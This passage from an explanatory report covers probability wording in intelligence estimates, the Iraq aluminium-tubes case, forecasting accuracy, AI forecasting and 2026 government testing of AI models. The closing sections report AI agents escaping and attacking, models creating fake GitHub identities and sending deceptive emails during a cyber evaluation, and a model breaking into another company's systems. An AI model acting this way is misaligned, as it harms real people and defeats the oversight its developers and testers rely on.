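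Wintle and her colleagues ran a similar test with Directive 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed them eight sentences from American intelligence reports. Each person gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the probability words. The other groups could also see each word's numerical range, with one group clicking to a table, another hovering over the word, and another reading the range in brackets beside it.

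Their measure penalised people for being more precise than the scale. Someone who read "likely" as 60 to 75 per cent scored only 60, although that range is within the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the answers without this penalty.

| What readers saw | Overlap with the official range | Overlap as rescored |
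|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could click or hover did so even once. The ranking hardly changed when Mandel and Irwin rescored the answers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports another experiment, with 1,202 people, in which numbers alone, or words with numbers, also worked better than words alone. Agencies could probably prevent a good deal of misunderstanding by printing a few extra figures.

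Agencies could base their scales of probability words on how people already use those words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood scales built this way better than the official ones. But such scales reflect average usage, and individuals differ a lot.

Professionals also interpret probability words differently from one another. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) asked 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets to put figures on English probability terms. Their figures for "remote chance", which means at most 5 per cent on the British scale, ranged from 5 to 65 per cent, with a median of 30. Their median for "realistic possibility" was 60 per cent, although the British term always means less than 50 per cent. English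 was not their first language, which may explain some of the spread, but many officials who read NATO reports are not native speakers either.

Most officials hear an estimate second-hand. In *Retelling Uncertainty*, a conference poster, Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) had 204 people pass messages along chains of four, each seeing only the previous person's version. One message was that a Russian anti-satellite missile was "likely" to be operational within three years, and other versions gave a 75 per cent chance or a range. The distortion grew with each retelling when the message used only words, but stayed level in all five formats that included a number. Low probabilities also drifted towards the middle more than high ones did, which matters for warnings about unlikely disasters.

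Vagueness sometimes helps the speaker. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports experiments in which people strategically chose words over numbers when they stood to gain by persuading their audience. The subjects included academic researchers describing results to government policymakers. An expert who knows the chance of an event is 57 per cent can call it "probable" without lying, and let the listener imagine a higher number.

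### The case against numbers

The British government avoids figures such as 55 per cent because readers might find them too precise, given that most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. Other critics worry that analysts may think about uncertainty in words and make mistakes when translating it into numbers. A third objection, close to that of Kent's poets, is that decision-makers mainly need the meaning of a finding. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, argues for giving them the "gist", the bottom line in context, because few of them have the specialist's background.

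*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the first two objections on 407 national security officials, most of them American lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents. In the first experiment, officials read fictional proposals, such as a raid to free three hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, while others read that there was a 65 per cent chance.

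In a sample of 199 officials who read only the hostage story, those given numbers supported the raid less than those given words, with averages of 4.52 and 5.33 out of 7. They also gave more support to waiting for more information, averaging 4.11 against 3.14. If numbers created a false sense of rigour, they should have made officials keener to act. Among the other 208 officials, who read three different proposals, numbers made no significant difference to overall support for acting. The experiment therefore gives no sign that numbers make officials readier to act, and only mixed evidence that they make officials more cautious. In the retelling experiment, however, people were readier to act on numbers than on words.

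The caution may simply come from how the researchers translated the words into numbers. They used 65 per cent for "likely" and 35 per cent for "unlikely", but the people in the Wintle study took the words to mean about 74 and 25 per cent. If the officers read the words the same way, the numbers made the raid look less likely to succeed and more likely to kill civilians than the words did.

The second experiment supports the worry about analysts. The 208 officials answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had average errors about 14 per cent larger than those who chose from seven phrases, though other ways of scoring the phrases cut the gap to between 6 and 11 per cent. The officials using percentages did worse mainly because they were overconfident. Their answers were on average 26 points away from 50 per cent,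 compared with 19 for those using phrases. Among the better-performing half of the officials, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Training may correct this. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' judgements in a study of 1,894 officials. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think someone had calculated the numbers, but they grew used to the practice.

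Dropping numbers also loses information if analysts can tell a 60 per cent chance from a 75 per cent one. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the broad categories that verbal scales use, which made them less accurate. On balance, the experiments support printing each probability word with its numerical range. An analyst who writes "likely (55–80%)" makes the meaning clear without suggesting that anyone measured the probability.

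### Probability and confidence

An estimate has a second kind of uncertainty, which depends on how good the evidence is. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50 per cent, and no further study will change that. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a foreign laboratory may also give a 50 per cent chance that it makes weapons, but one good photograph could move that to 5 or 95 per cent. Analysts call the coin estimate high-confidence and the laboratory estimate low-confidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence".

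The distinction between probability and confidence matters most to an official who can delay a decision. Low confidence is a reason to collect more evidence first, but waiting gains little if new evidence is unlikely to change the probability.

Briefings easily confuse confidence with likelihood. Someone who shortens an assessment of "high confidence" that an attack is "unlikely" can turn it into high confidence in the danger, and "likely, with low confidence" can become "not very likely". Directive 203 therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low, and state what could change the judgement.

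The American rule has not ended the confusion. A 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University found that agencies still disagreed about what should determine a confidence level, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". It also warned that likelihood and confidence are not fully separate. Calling an invasion "almost certain" with "low confidence" makes no sense, because evidence poor enough to warrant low confidence cannot justify near certainty.

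### Four likely steps

A summary can also be wrong when every sentence behind it is right. Suppose analysts conclude that a foreign laboratory could soon threaten other countries with a new germ weapon. This requires that it has the equipment, that its staff know the method, that the product survives storage and that the government has approved its use. The analysts judge each of these, taken on its own, "likely", at 70 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is

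0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24, or 24 per cent.

On the American scale that is "unlikely". But someone condensing the report sees "likely" four times and may well use it for the conclusion, which makes the threat sound almost three times as probable as it is. Even at 80 per cent for each step, the top of the range for "likely", the chance of all four is only 41 per cent. Each step would have to reach about 86 per cent for the conclusion to be "likely".

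But the steps may not be independent. If one fact, such as a secret order to build the weapon, explains all of them, they will tend to be true or false together, and the conclusion could be as probable as a single step (70 per cent). A careful summary therefore has to include how the steps depend on one another.

The same mistake can hide a danger. If a disaster could happen in four independent ways, each "unlikely" at 30 per cent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. A summary that repeats "unlikely" would make a probable disaster seem improbable. Readers given only words cannot easily check either case. Dhami and colleagues cite evidence that analysts combine verbal probabilities by guesswork, and Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* that nobody teaches people to do arithmetic with such words.

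### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy about 60,000 tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a cylinder, called a rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The alloy is light and strong enough for rotors. The technical question was whether Iraq wanted the tubes for that purpose or for something else. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report and the 2005 report of the Robb-Silberman Commission, appointed by President Bush, describe how US intelligence agencies answered it.

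On 10 April 2001 the CIA told senior officials that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The next day the Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, replied that this use was possible but doubtful. The tubes were half the diameter of a centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990, and the specialists thought the 3.3-millimetre walls were much too thick. In May the department pointed out that Iraq had bought similar tubes before to make 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The new tubes matched those rockets in alloy and dimensions.

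CIA analysts answered that the alloy was too expensive, and the tolerances too tight, for a rocket. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in foreign conventional weapons, supported them and judged rockets a highly unlikely use. The centre was wrong. Iraq had copied an Italian rocket, the Medusa, which was made from the same alloy to similar tolerances. The Robb-Silberman Commission found that the centre could and should have discovered this.

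The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 included the dispute. According to its key judgements, most agencies believed that Iraq's attempts to buy tubes and other equipment were "compelling evidence" of a renewed enrichment effort. A sentence in brackets added that the Energy Department "assesses that the tubes probably are not part of the program". The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's technical view and set out a longer dissent at the end of the key judgements.

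Anyone who read the first few pages could see the dissent. But the bracketed sentence omitted the rocket and the fact that the dissenters were the centrifuge specialists. The phrase "most agencies" also made the question look like a vote, although few of the agencies had comparable expertise. The Energy Department weakened its position by agreeing, on other grounds, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate also used confidence levels without explaining them.

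### What reached the president and the United Nations

President Bush received intelligence on Iraq through daily briefs as well as the estimate. The commission called these briefs "if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate, and criticised their headlines and their repetition of the same thin reporting. Press accounts conflict on whether the CIA's one-page summary of the estimate for Bush included any dissents. In 2004 the New York Times, citing congressional officials, reported that it contained none. In 2006 the National Journal reported that it mentioned the State and Energy Departments' view of the tubes.

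The public heard about the tubes before the estimate existed. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Four days later Bush told the United Nations that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon". Neither mentioned the dispute about the tubes, which was more than a year old.

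An unclassified CIA paper published on 4 October said that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but that "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that "some" included the Energy Department. The Senate committee also found that the paper had dropped phrases such as "we judge" from other conclusions, which made estimates look like facts.

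Colin Powell, the secretary of state, restored part of the dissent on 5 February 2003, when he acknowledged to the UN Security Council that experts disagreed and that some thought the tubes were for rockets. He then argued against those experts, saying that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets. Two days earlier, his own department's analysts had told him that the most comparable American rocket used the same alloy and had similar tolerances.

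On 7 March the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence of any use for the tubes except rockets. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed that the tubes were for rockets. It also rejected the claim that two captured trailers were weapons laboratories. The Senate committee concluded that the information available before the war already pointed to rockets, so the handling of the tubes can be faulted without hindsight.

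### The British dossier

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons. In 2004 a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, compared it with the secret assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which advises ministers. In March 2002 the JIC had called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy". The dossier did not make such limits clear, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

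The Butler Review found that the dossier's judgements "went to (although not beyond) the outer limits of the intelligence available". It called the missing warnings a serious weakness, because readers could think the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. The JIC, which had written the original caveats, agreed to the text without them.

The British were more careful than the Americans about the tubes. They wrote in their dossier that no definitive intelligence linked the tubes to a nuclear programme. But they left out the JIC's finding that Iraq would have to re-engineer the tubes substantially to use them in centrifuges. The Butler Review thought this omission materially strengthened the impression that the tubes had a nuclear purpose. The dossier also repeated a report that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this was thought to mean battlefield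 weapons, not long-range missiles.

### Where each loss occurred

| Step | What the message lost |
|---|---|
| Result | Nothing: the Energy Department had the tubes' dimensions and the match with the rocket |
| Claim | The rocket explanation, which the CIA and the army's centre rejected |
| Written estimate | The dissenters' expertise and main reason, though their conclusion survived in brackets |
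| Summary | In the CIA's public paper, the dissenters' names; in the British dossier, the need for re-engineering and the warnings about thin intelligence |
| Oral briefing | In Rice's and Bush's statements, the whole dispute; in Powell's, the answer to his argument about tolerances |
| Decision | Attention to the dissent that remained |

Congress voted on the war in October 2002, but The Washington Post reported that no more than six senators had read past the estimate's five-page summary. The summary did include the Energy Department's dissent, so a senator who read nothing else could still have asked why the centrifuge specialists disagreed.

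Directive 203 now requires analysts to alert readers to significant disagreements between agencies. This should help with the written estimate, but not with the speeches officials base on it. Kent's office once had to produce tables of figures that rested mostly on assumptions. Fearing that someone would use the figures without the accompanying warnings, the office printed a notice in red across each table forbidding this.

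## How accurate expert estimates have been, and what improves them

Historians and official inquiries mostly study failures, such as the missile gap and the Iraqi tubes, which can make expert advice seem less reliable than it is. To learn how often experts are right, researchers have to collect all the forecasts a group made over some period, including the dull ones, and check them against events.

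### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the events they call 80 per cent likely will happen. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 80 per cent:

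- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Researchers average the scores over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Useful forecasts are well calibrated and also discriminate, which means they give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but gets a Brier score of 0.21 and doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

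### The Canadian analysts

Most agencies cannot calculate these scores because their analysts seldom put numbers on their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found an exception in 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. Between March 2005 and December 2011, these analysts used a nine-value scale to assign probabilities to most of their forecasts in internal drafts. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts then established what had happened.

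The analysts put 94 per cent of 1,514 forecasts on the correct side of 50 per cent, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who always forecast the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was that they were too cautious, and they would have been better calibrated if they had said 90 per cent instead of 75, and 10 instead of 25. Adjusting the whole scale in this way cut the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although the researchers worked out the adjustment from the same forecasts they tested it on.

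They left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly because the wording was too vague to tell whether the event had happened. Including these with partial scores raised the average score only to 0.090.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers suspected that the questions were easy. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), they pointed out that 59 per cent of the forecasts were for less than six months ahead and that the coders had rated each question's difficulty after the event. They also noted that the Brier score treats a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad, so an analyst who was wrong only once but "missed World War III" could still have the best score.

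Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested forecast accuracy again in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, with 2,013 forecasts that used probability words. These were also well calibrated but too cautious. The analysts did as well on the key judgements as on the rest, which suggests that trivial forecasts had not inflated the results.

The Canadian record is good evidence that regional specialists can forecast political events a few months ahead. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of new technologies, because experts making them lack past cases like the many failed ceasefires a Middle East analyst has seen. Nobody at Livermore, for example, had seen an X-ray laser shoot down a missile.

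### Tetlock's experts and the forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's earlier results were much worse for experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he collected forecasts over about twenty years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. On average the experts did roughly as well as someone who gave each outcome an equal chance.

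The experts were more accurate than undergraduates but less accurate than simple statistical models, and they were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes estimated that even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than those who fitted everything to one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs.

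Differences in working conditions may explain much of the gap. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity and often asked about events five or more years away, while the Canadian analysts had to defend short-term forecasts to managers and colleagues. Tetlock's findings are probably the better guide to advice on emerging technology, which often looks far ahead and has to rely on theory because there are few past cases.

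Between 2011 and 2015, American intelligence agencies paid for forecasting tournaments. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, five university groups competed on hundreds of questions, such as whether navies would clash in the South China Sea. They could use any method, and the best Brier score won. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers ran with volunteers from around the world, came first. It called its best performers superforecasters.

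*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events in two years of forecasting tournaments. The same people tended to do well throughout, so their success was not just luck. People forecast better if they had training in probability or worked in teams that shared information. The tournaments included randomised experiments, which makes them better evidence on how to improve forecasts than studies of an agency's old reports. But the questions closed fairly soon, and few were about whether an untried device would work.

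### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The comparison became a popular argument against deferring to people with access to secrets.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock's narrower claim that the project beat a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies by 25 or 30 per cent. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price serves as the group's forecast.

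*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls the popular version a misconception. It cites a study by Goldstein and colleagues in which the project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23, a difference of about 35 per cent. Part of that difference arose because the project combined its forecasts with a weighting formula, while the agencies used a market price. Ignatius may have seen other data, because fewer than a fifth of the study's questions had closed when his column appeared.

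Bets in an internal market also differ from finished estimates, which colleagues and managers review. Still, the comparison suggests that secret information gave the analysts no large advantage on questions of this kind, though it might give them one on a question about a hidden weapons laboratory.

### Old forecasts of new technology

Several researchers have scored technology forecasts made for or about the armed forces. The hit rates they found range from 14 to 76 per cent, partly because they disagree about what counts as a hit.

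STAR21, a 1992 study for the US Army, forecast progress on 104 topics about 15 years ahead. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked senior Army scientists to grade the study. Their verdicts were split about evenly among "about right", too optimistic, wrong and missed entirely, and they found the study too pessimistic on very few topics. They gave it a C overall. The most important development it missed was the World Wide Web.

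In a review for the Pentagon, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test of timing. They counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period either side of the predicted date, so an event forecast for ten years ahead had to happen between years seven and thirteen. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

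Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much higher figure. They judged 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 to be 76 per cent accurate. A technology counted if, by 2020, anyone in an advanced country had proved a complete system in tests, put it on sale or begun using it, even experimentally.

| Study | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
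|---|---|---|
| Lyons and colleagues | Army scientists judged the forecast "about right" | Roughly a quarter |
| Fye and colleagues | The event happened near the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Kott and Perconti | The technology existed by 2020 | 76% (information technology 87%, physical technology 65%) |

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) repeated the 76 per cent figure for NATO, but officials should not expect that accuracy from their own advisers. Kott and Perconti both held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, and all ten of their assessors worked for the Army. One of their five sources was a novel. They discarded vague statements and removed caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became an unqualified prediction, and nobody can now check whether the forecasts were well calibrated. They also did not count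 technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, so a forecaster who missed the Web could still get a perfect score. They acknowledge that this omission is a serious limitation.

The studies agree more on which technologies are predictable. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti cite a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which found that about 80 per cent of those about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the rest. The reviewer suggested that this was because computing already had steady trends in cost and performance to extrapolate from.

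Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, likewise found that forecasts based on trends beat expert opinion. The study covered economics, energy and other civilian subjects as well as technology, but she could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned her work, looked for other systematic studies of long-range forecasts and concluded in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that they all had serious limitations.

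Scientists can also be too hopeful about their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, researchers gave their own trials an average 72 per cent chance of closing on time, and only 13 per cent did. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts predicted the results of five attempts to repeat laboratory studies. Their average Brier score was 0.40, worse than answering 50 per cent every time. All five attempts failed, so optimistic forecasts scored very badly. An official who asks an inventor for a completion date should still expect similar optimism.

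### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Intelligence agencies teach analysts "structured analytic techniques", set procedures meant to reduce bias. In the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations, marks which evidence contradicts each one and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies adopted such methods because respected insiders vouched for them, without testing them properly, and that some may make analysis worse.

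An experiment by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), gives some support to this criticism. Analysts who had just learned to analyse competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate on a probability problem than colleagues who had not. A method in which experts rate how closely past cases resemble the present one has had better results. It raised accuracy from 32 to 46 per cent in predicting decisions in eight conflicts, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. The method depends on similar past cases, so it may help least with a truly new technology.

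A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group's view. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than devil's advocates did. The experiment didn't measure the accuracy of forecasts, but it suggests that an agency would do better to bring in the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists than to ask someone who believes the group's view to argue against it.

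The evidence on competing teams is mixed. Team B made the American estimate of Soviet missile accuracy worse, while the forecasting tournaments helped identify better methods. The tournament organisers could score each team against events within months, whereas the officials who compared Team B's work with the CIA's could judge only the arguments.

Numerical forecasts make such scoring possible, and the Canadian study shows that scores can reveal a correctable fault. It is less clear that scoring alone makes analysts more accurate, because the tournaments' best forecasters often also had training and teammates. A forecast about 2050 cannot be scored soon enough to help, but reviewers can judge its reasoning. In *Better Together*, 15 people used the American standards for analysts to rate 64 reports. Individual ratings were unreliable, but averages across raters were consistent, and the researchers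 recommend using at least three.

Averaging independent forecasts has the best support as a way to improve accuracy, partly because the average forecast never scores worse than the experts do on average. Suppose three experts give an event chances of 90, 60 and 30 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their average forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16. In the experiment on competing hypotheses, the researchers cut the analysts' error by 61 per cent by adjusting each person's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging across people.

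Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. In August 1960, even the lowest American forecast of Soviet missile launchers was about 12 times too high, so no average of the agencies' forecasts could have been accurate.

### AI forecasts as a separate check

AI systems can now quickly and cheaply produce a good second forecast, which used to take officials weeks and a team of skilled people. In the summer of 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of its ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time.

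The professionals' lead of 0.26 points means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the AI team did. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points, or about 22 per cent. A statistical tie does not prove that the teams are equally accurate, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another set of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. It also suspected the AI systems of copying betting markets, since an earlier model's forecasts had almost exactly matched the market prices it was shown. The first objection doesn't apply to the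 Metaculus result, because people and machines forecast during the same season.

An official's staff could use AI to check a briefing by turning its main claims into questions with dates and clear answers. In 1960 they might have asked whether photographs would confirm more than 50 Soviet launchers by July 1961. They would get the AI forecast before the briefing and compare it with the briefing afterwards. If the two differed widely, the official would know what to ask about, though not which was wrong.

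The check is useful only if it is independent. An AI system that has read the briefing, or the same press reports as the briefer, may repeat the briefer's error. If the briefer is an AI company, the system should not run on that company's model. Much of the evidence may also be secret, and a commercial system outside the government's secure networks would not have access to it. This would have been a serious limitation in assessing Russian plans to invade Ukraine, but a minor one for the aluminium tubes, where the important clue was the dimensions of a known rocket.

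Officials also often need to know what will happen if they act. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that researchers he spoke to still thought the systems were behind the best people. He adds that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

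Estimates for rare disasters are even harder to check, because you need a very long record to tell whether a small probability is right. Suppose an AI system gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, when the true chance is 3 per cent. There is about a one-in-five chance that no more than one will happen, and the system would then look well calibrated even though it had understated the risk by a factor of three.

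## How AI companies and evaluators now brief governments

Officials can test a new AI model if its developer lets them, whereas the analysts who misjudged the Soviet missile force in 1960 could not inspect the missiles. But only a few companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and officials learn little about an unreleased one unless its developer cooperates. During 2026 the American government set up several ways to find out what these models can do.

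| Route | Who controls it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access agreements, from May | CAISI runs the tests, and companies decide whether to release | Which companies agreed |
| Classified test, ordered in June | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered | That the test exists |
| Review before release, from August | A group of administration officials | Press accounts of the terms |
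| Super Intelligence Force, from October | The director of national intelligence | Its members and deadline |
| Private reports of dangerous findings | The company decides when to report, then consults officials about publication | Whatever the two sides release |

### Early access and the classified test

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine their most advanced models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks, before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted limited testing under President Biden. Officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), so a company could presumably release a model despite an unwelcome finding.

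The government soon became more forceful. The Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable them. The department dropped the controls in late June, after Anthropic added safeguards. The administration also pressed OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners first. OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July, saying the government had approved the release. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not describe the changes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government's testers found a real danger, or whether OpenAI fixed it.

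In June President Trump signed an executive order telling national security agencies to create classified tests for AI models, according to Defense One (2026). The order lets officials classify the process for deciding what counts as a "covered frontier model" and gives the decision to the director of the NSA, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes, and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

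The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, June 2026), the senator called the NSA's expertise critical for dealing with the security risks of leading models. But he also credited CAISI with helping outside researchers and companies study models themselves. A classified test is much less useful to those researchers because they cannot see how it works or repeat it.

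### The unpublished review

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary review of new models. The administration does not plan to publish the terms. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from press reports and Nolan's unnamed sources.

According to these accounts, a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several parts of the administration then review it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limits on use by the developer's own staff. The review covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk.

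Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This should make the results more accurate, because further training can give a model abilities that an early version lacks. But officials may then discover a problem after the company has planned its launch, when it has the most to lose from a delay.

The limit on staff access addresses the danger of companies using powerful models internally before anyone outside has examined them, which many earlier proposals overlooked. Nolan notes that an unreleased model was partly responsible for attacks by OpenAI's escaped AI agents that summer.

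Companies can decline the review, but they may not have felt entirely free to do so, because they all knew that the Commerce Department had recently forced one of them to disable two models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The week before, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former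 AI adviser.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

All these members are serving or former officials. Trump said the force would consult AI companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and others, so outside experts may give their views but will not write the conclusions. This differs from the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members were scientists with careers elsewhere. Anthropic must also deal with a force that includes Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the company's exclusion from Pentagon contracts.

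### What Britain published

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models for a government, but it has told the public about a test that went wrong. During its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

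The institute also reported that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents. It had given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, so the public versions might not behave the same way. A minister who heard only "19 attacks" would probably think the problem was more common and less dependent on the test conditions than it was.

A government body can evidently publish an embarrassing result without revealing its whole test, though one such case does not show that the institute publishes everything important. American companies have also disclosed such failures. Meta, for example, reported that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after Irregular, a private testing firm, set up the test incorrectly.

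### The encryption warnings

An important known case of AI companies briefing a government concerns encryption, which protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude. One seriously weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

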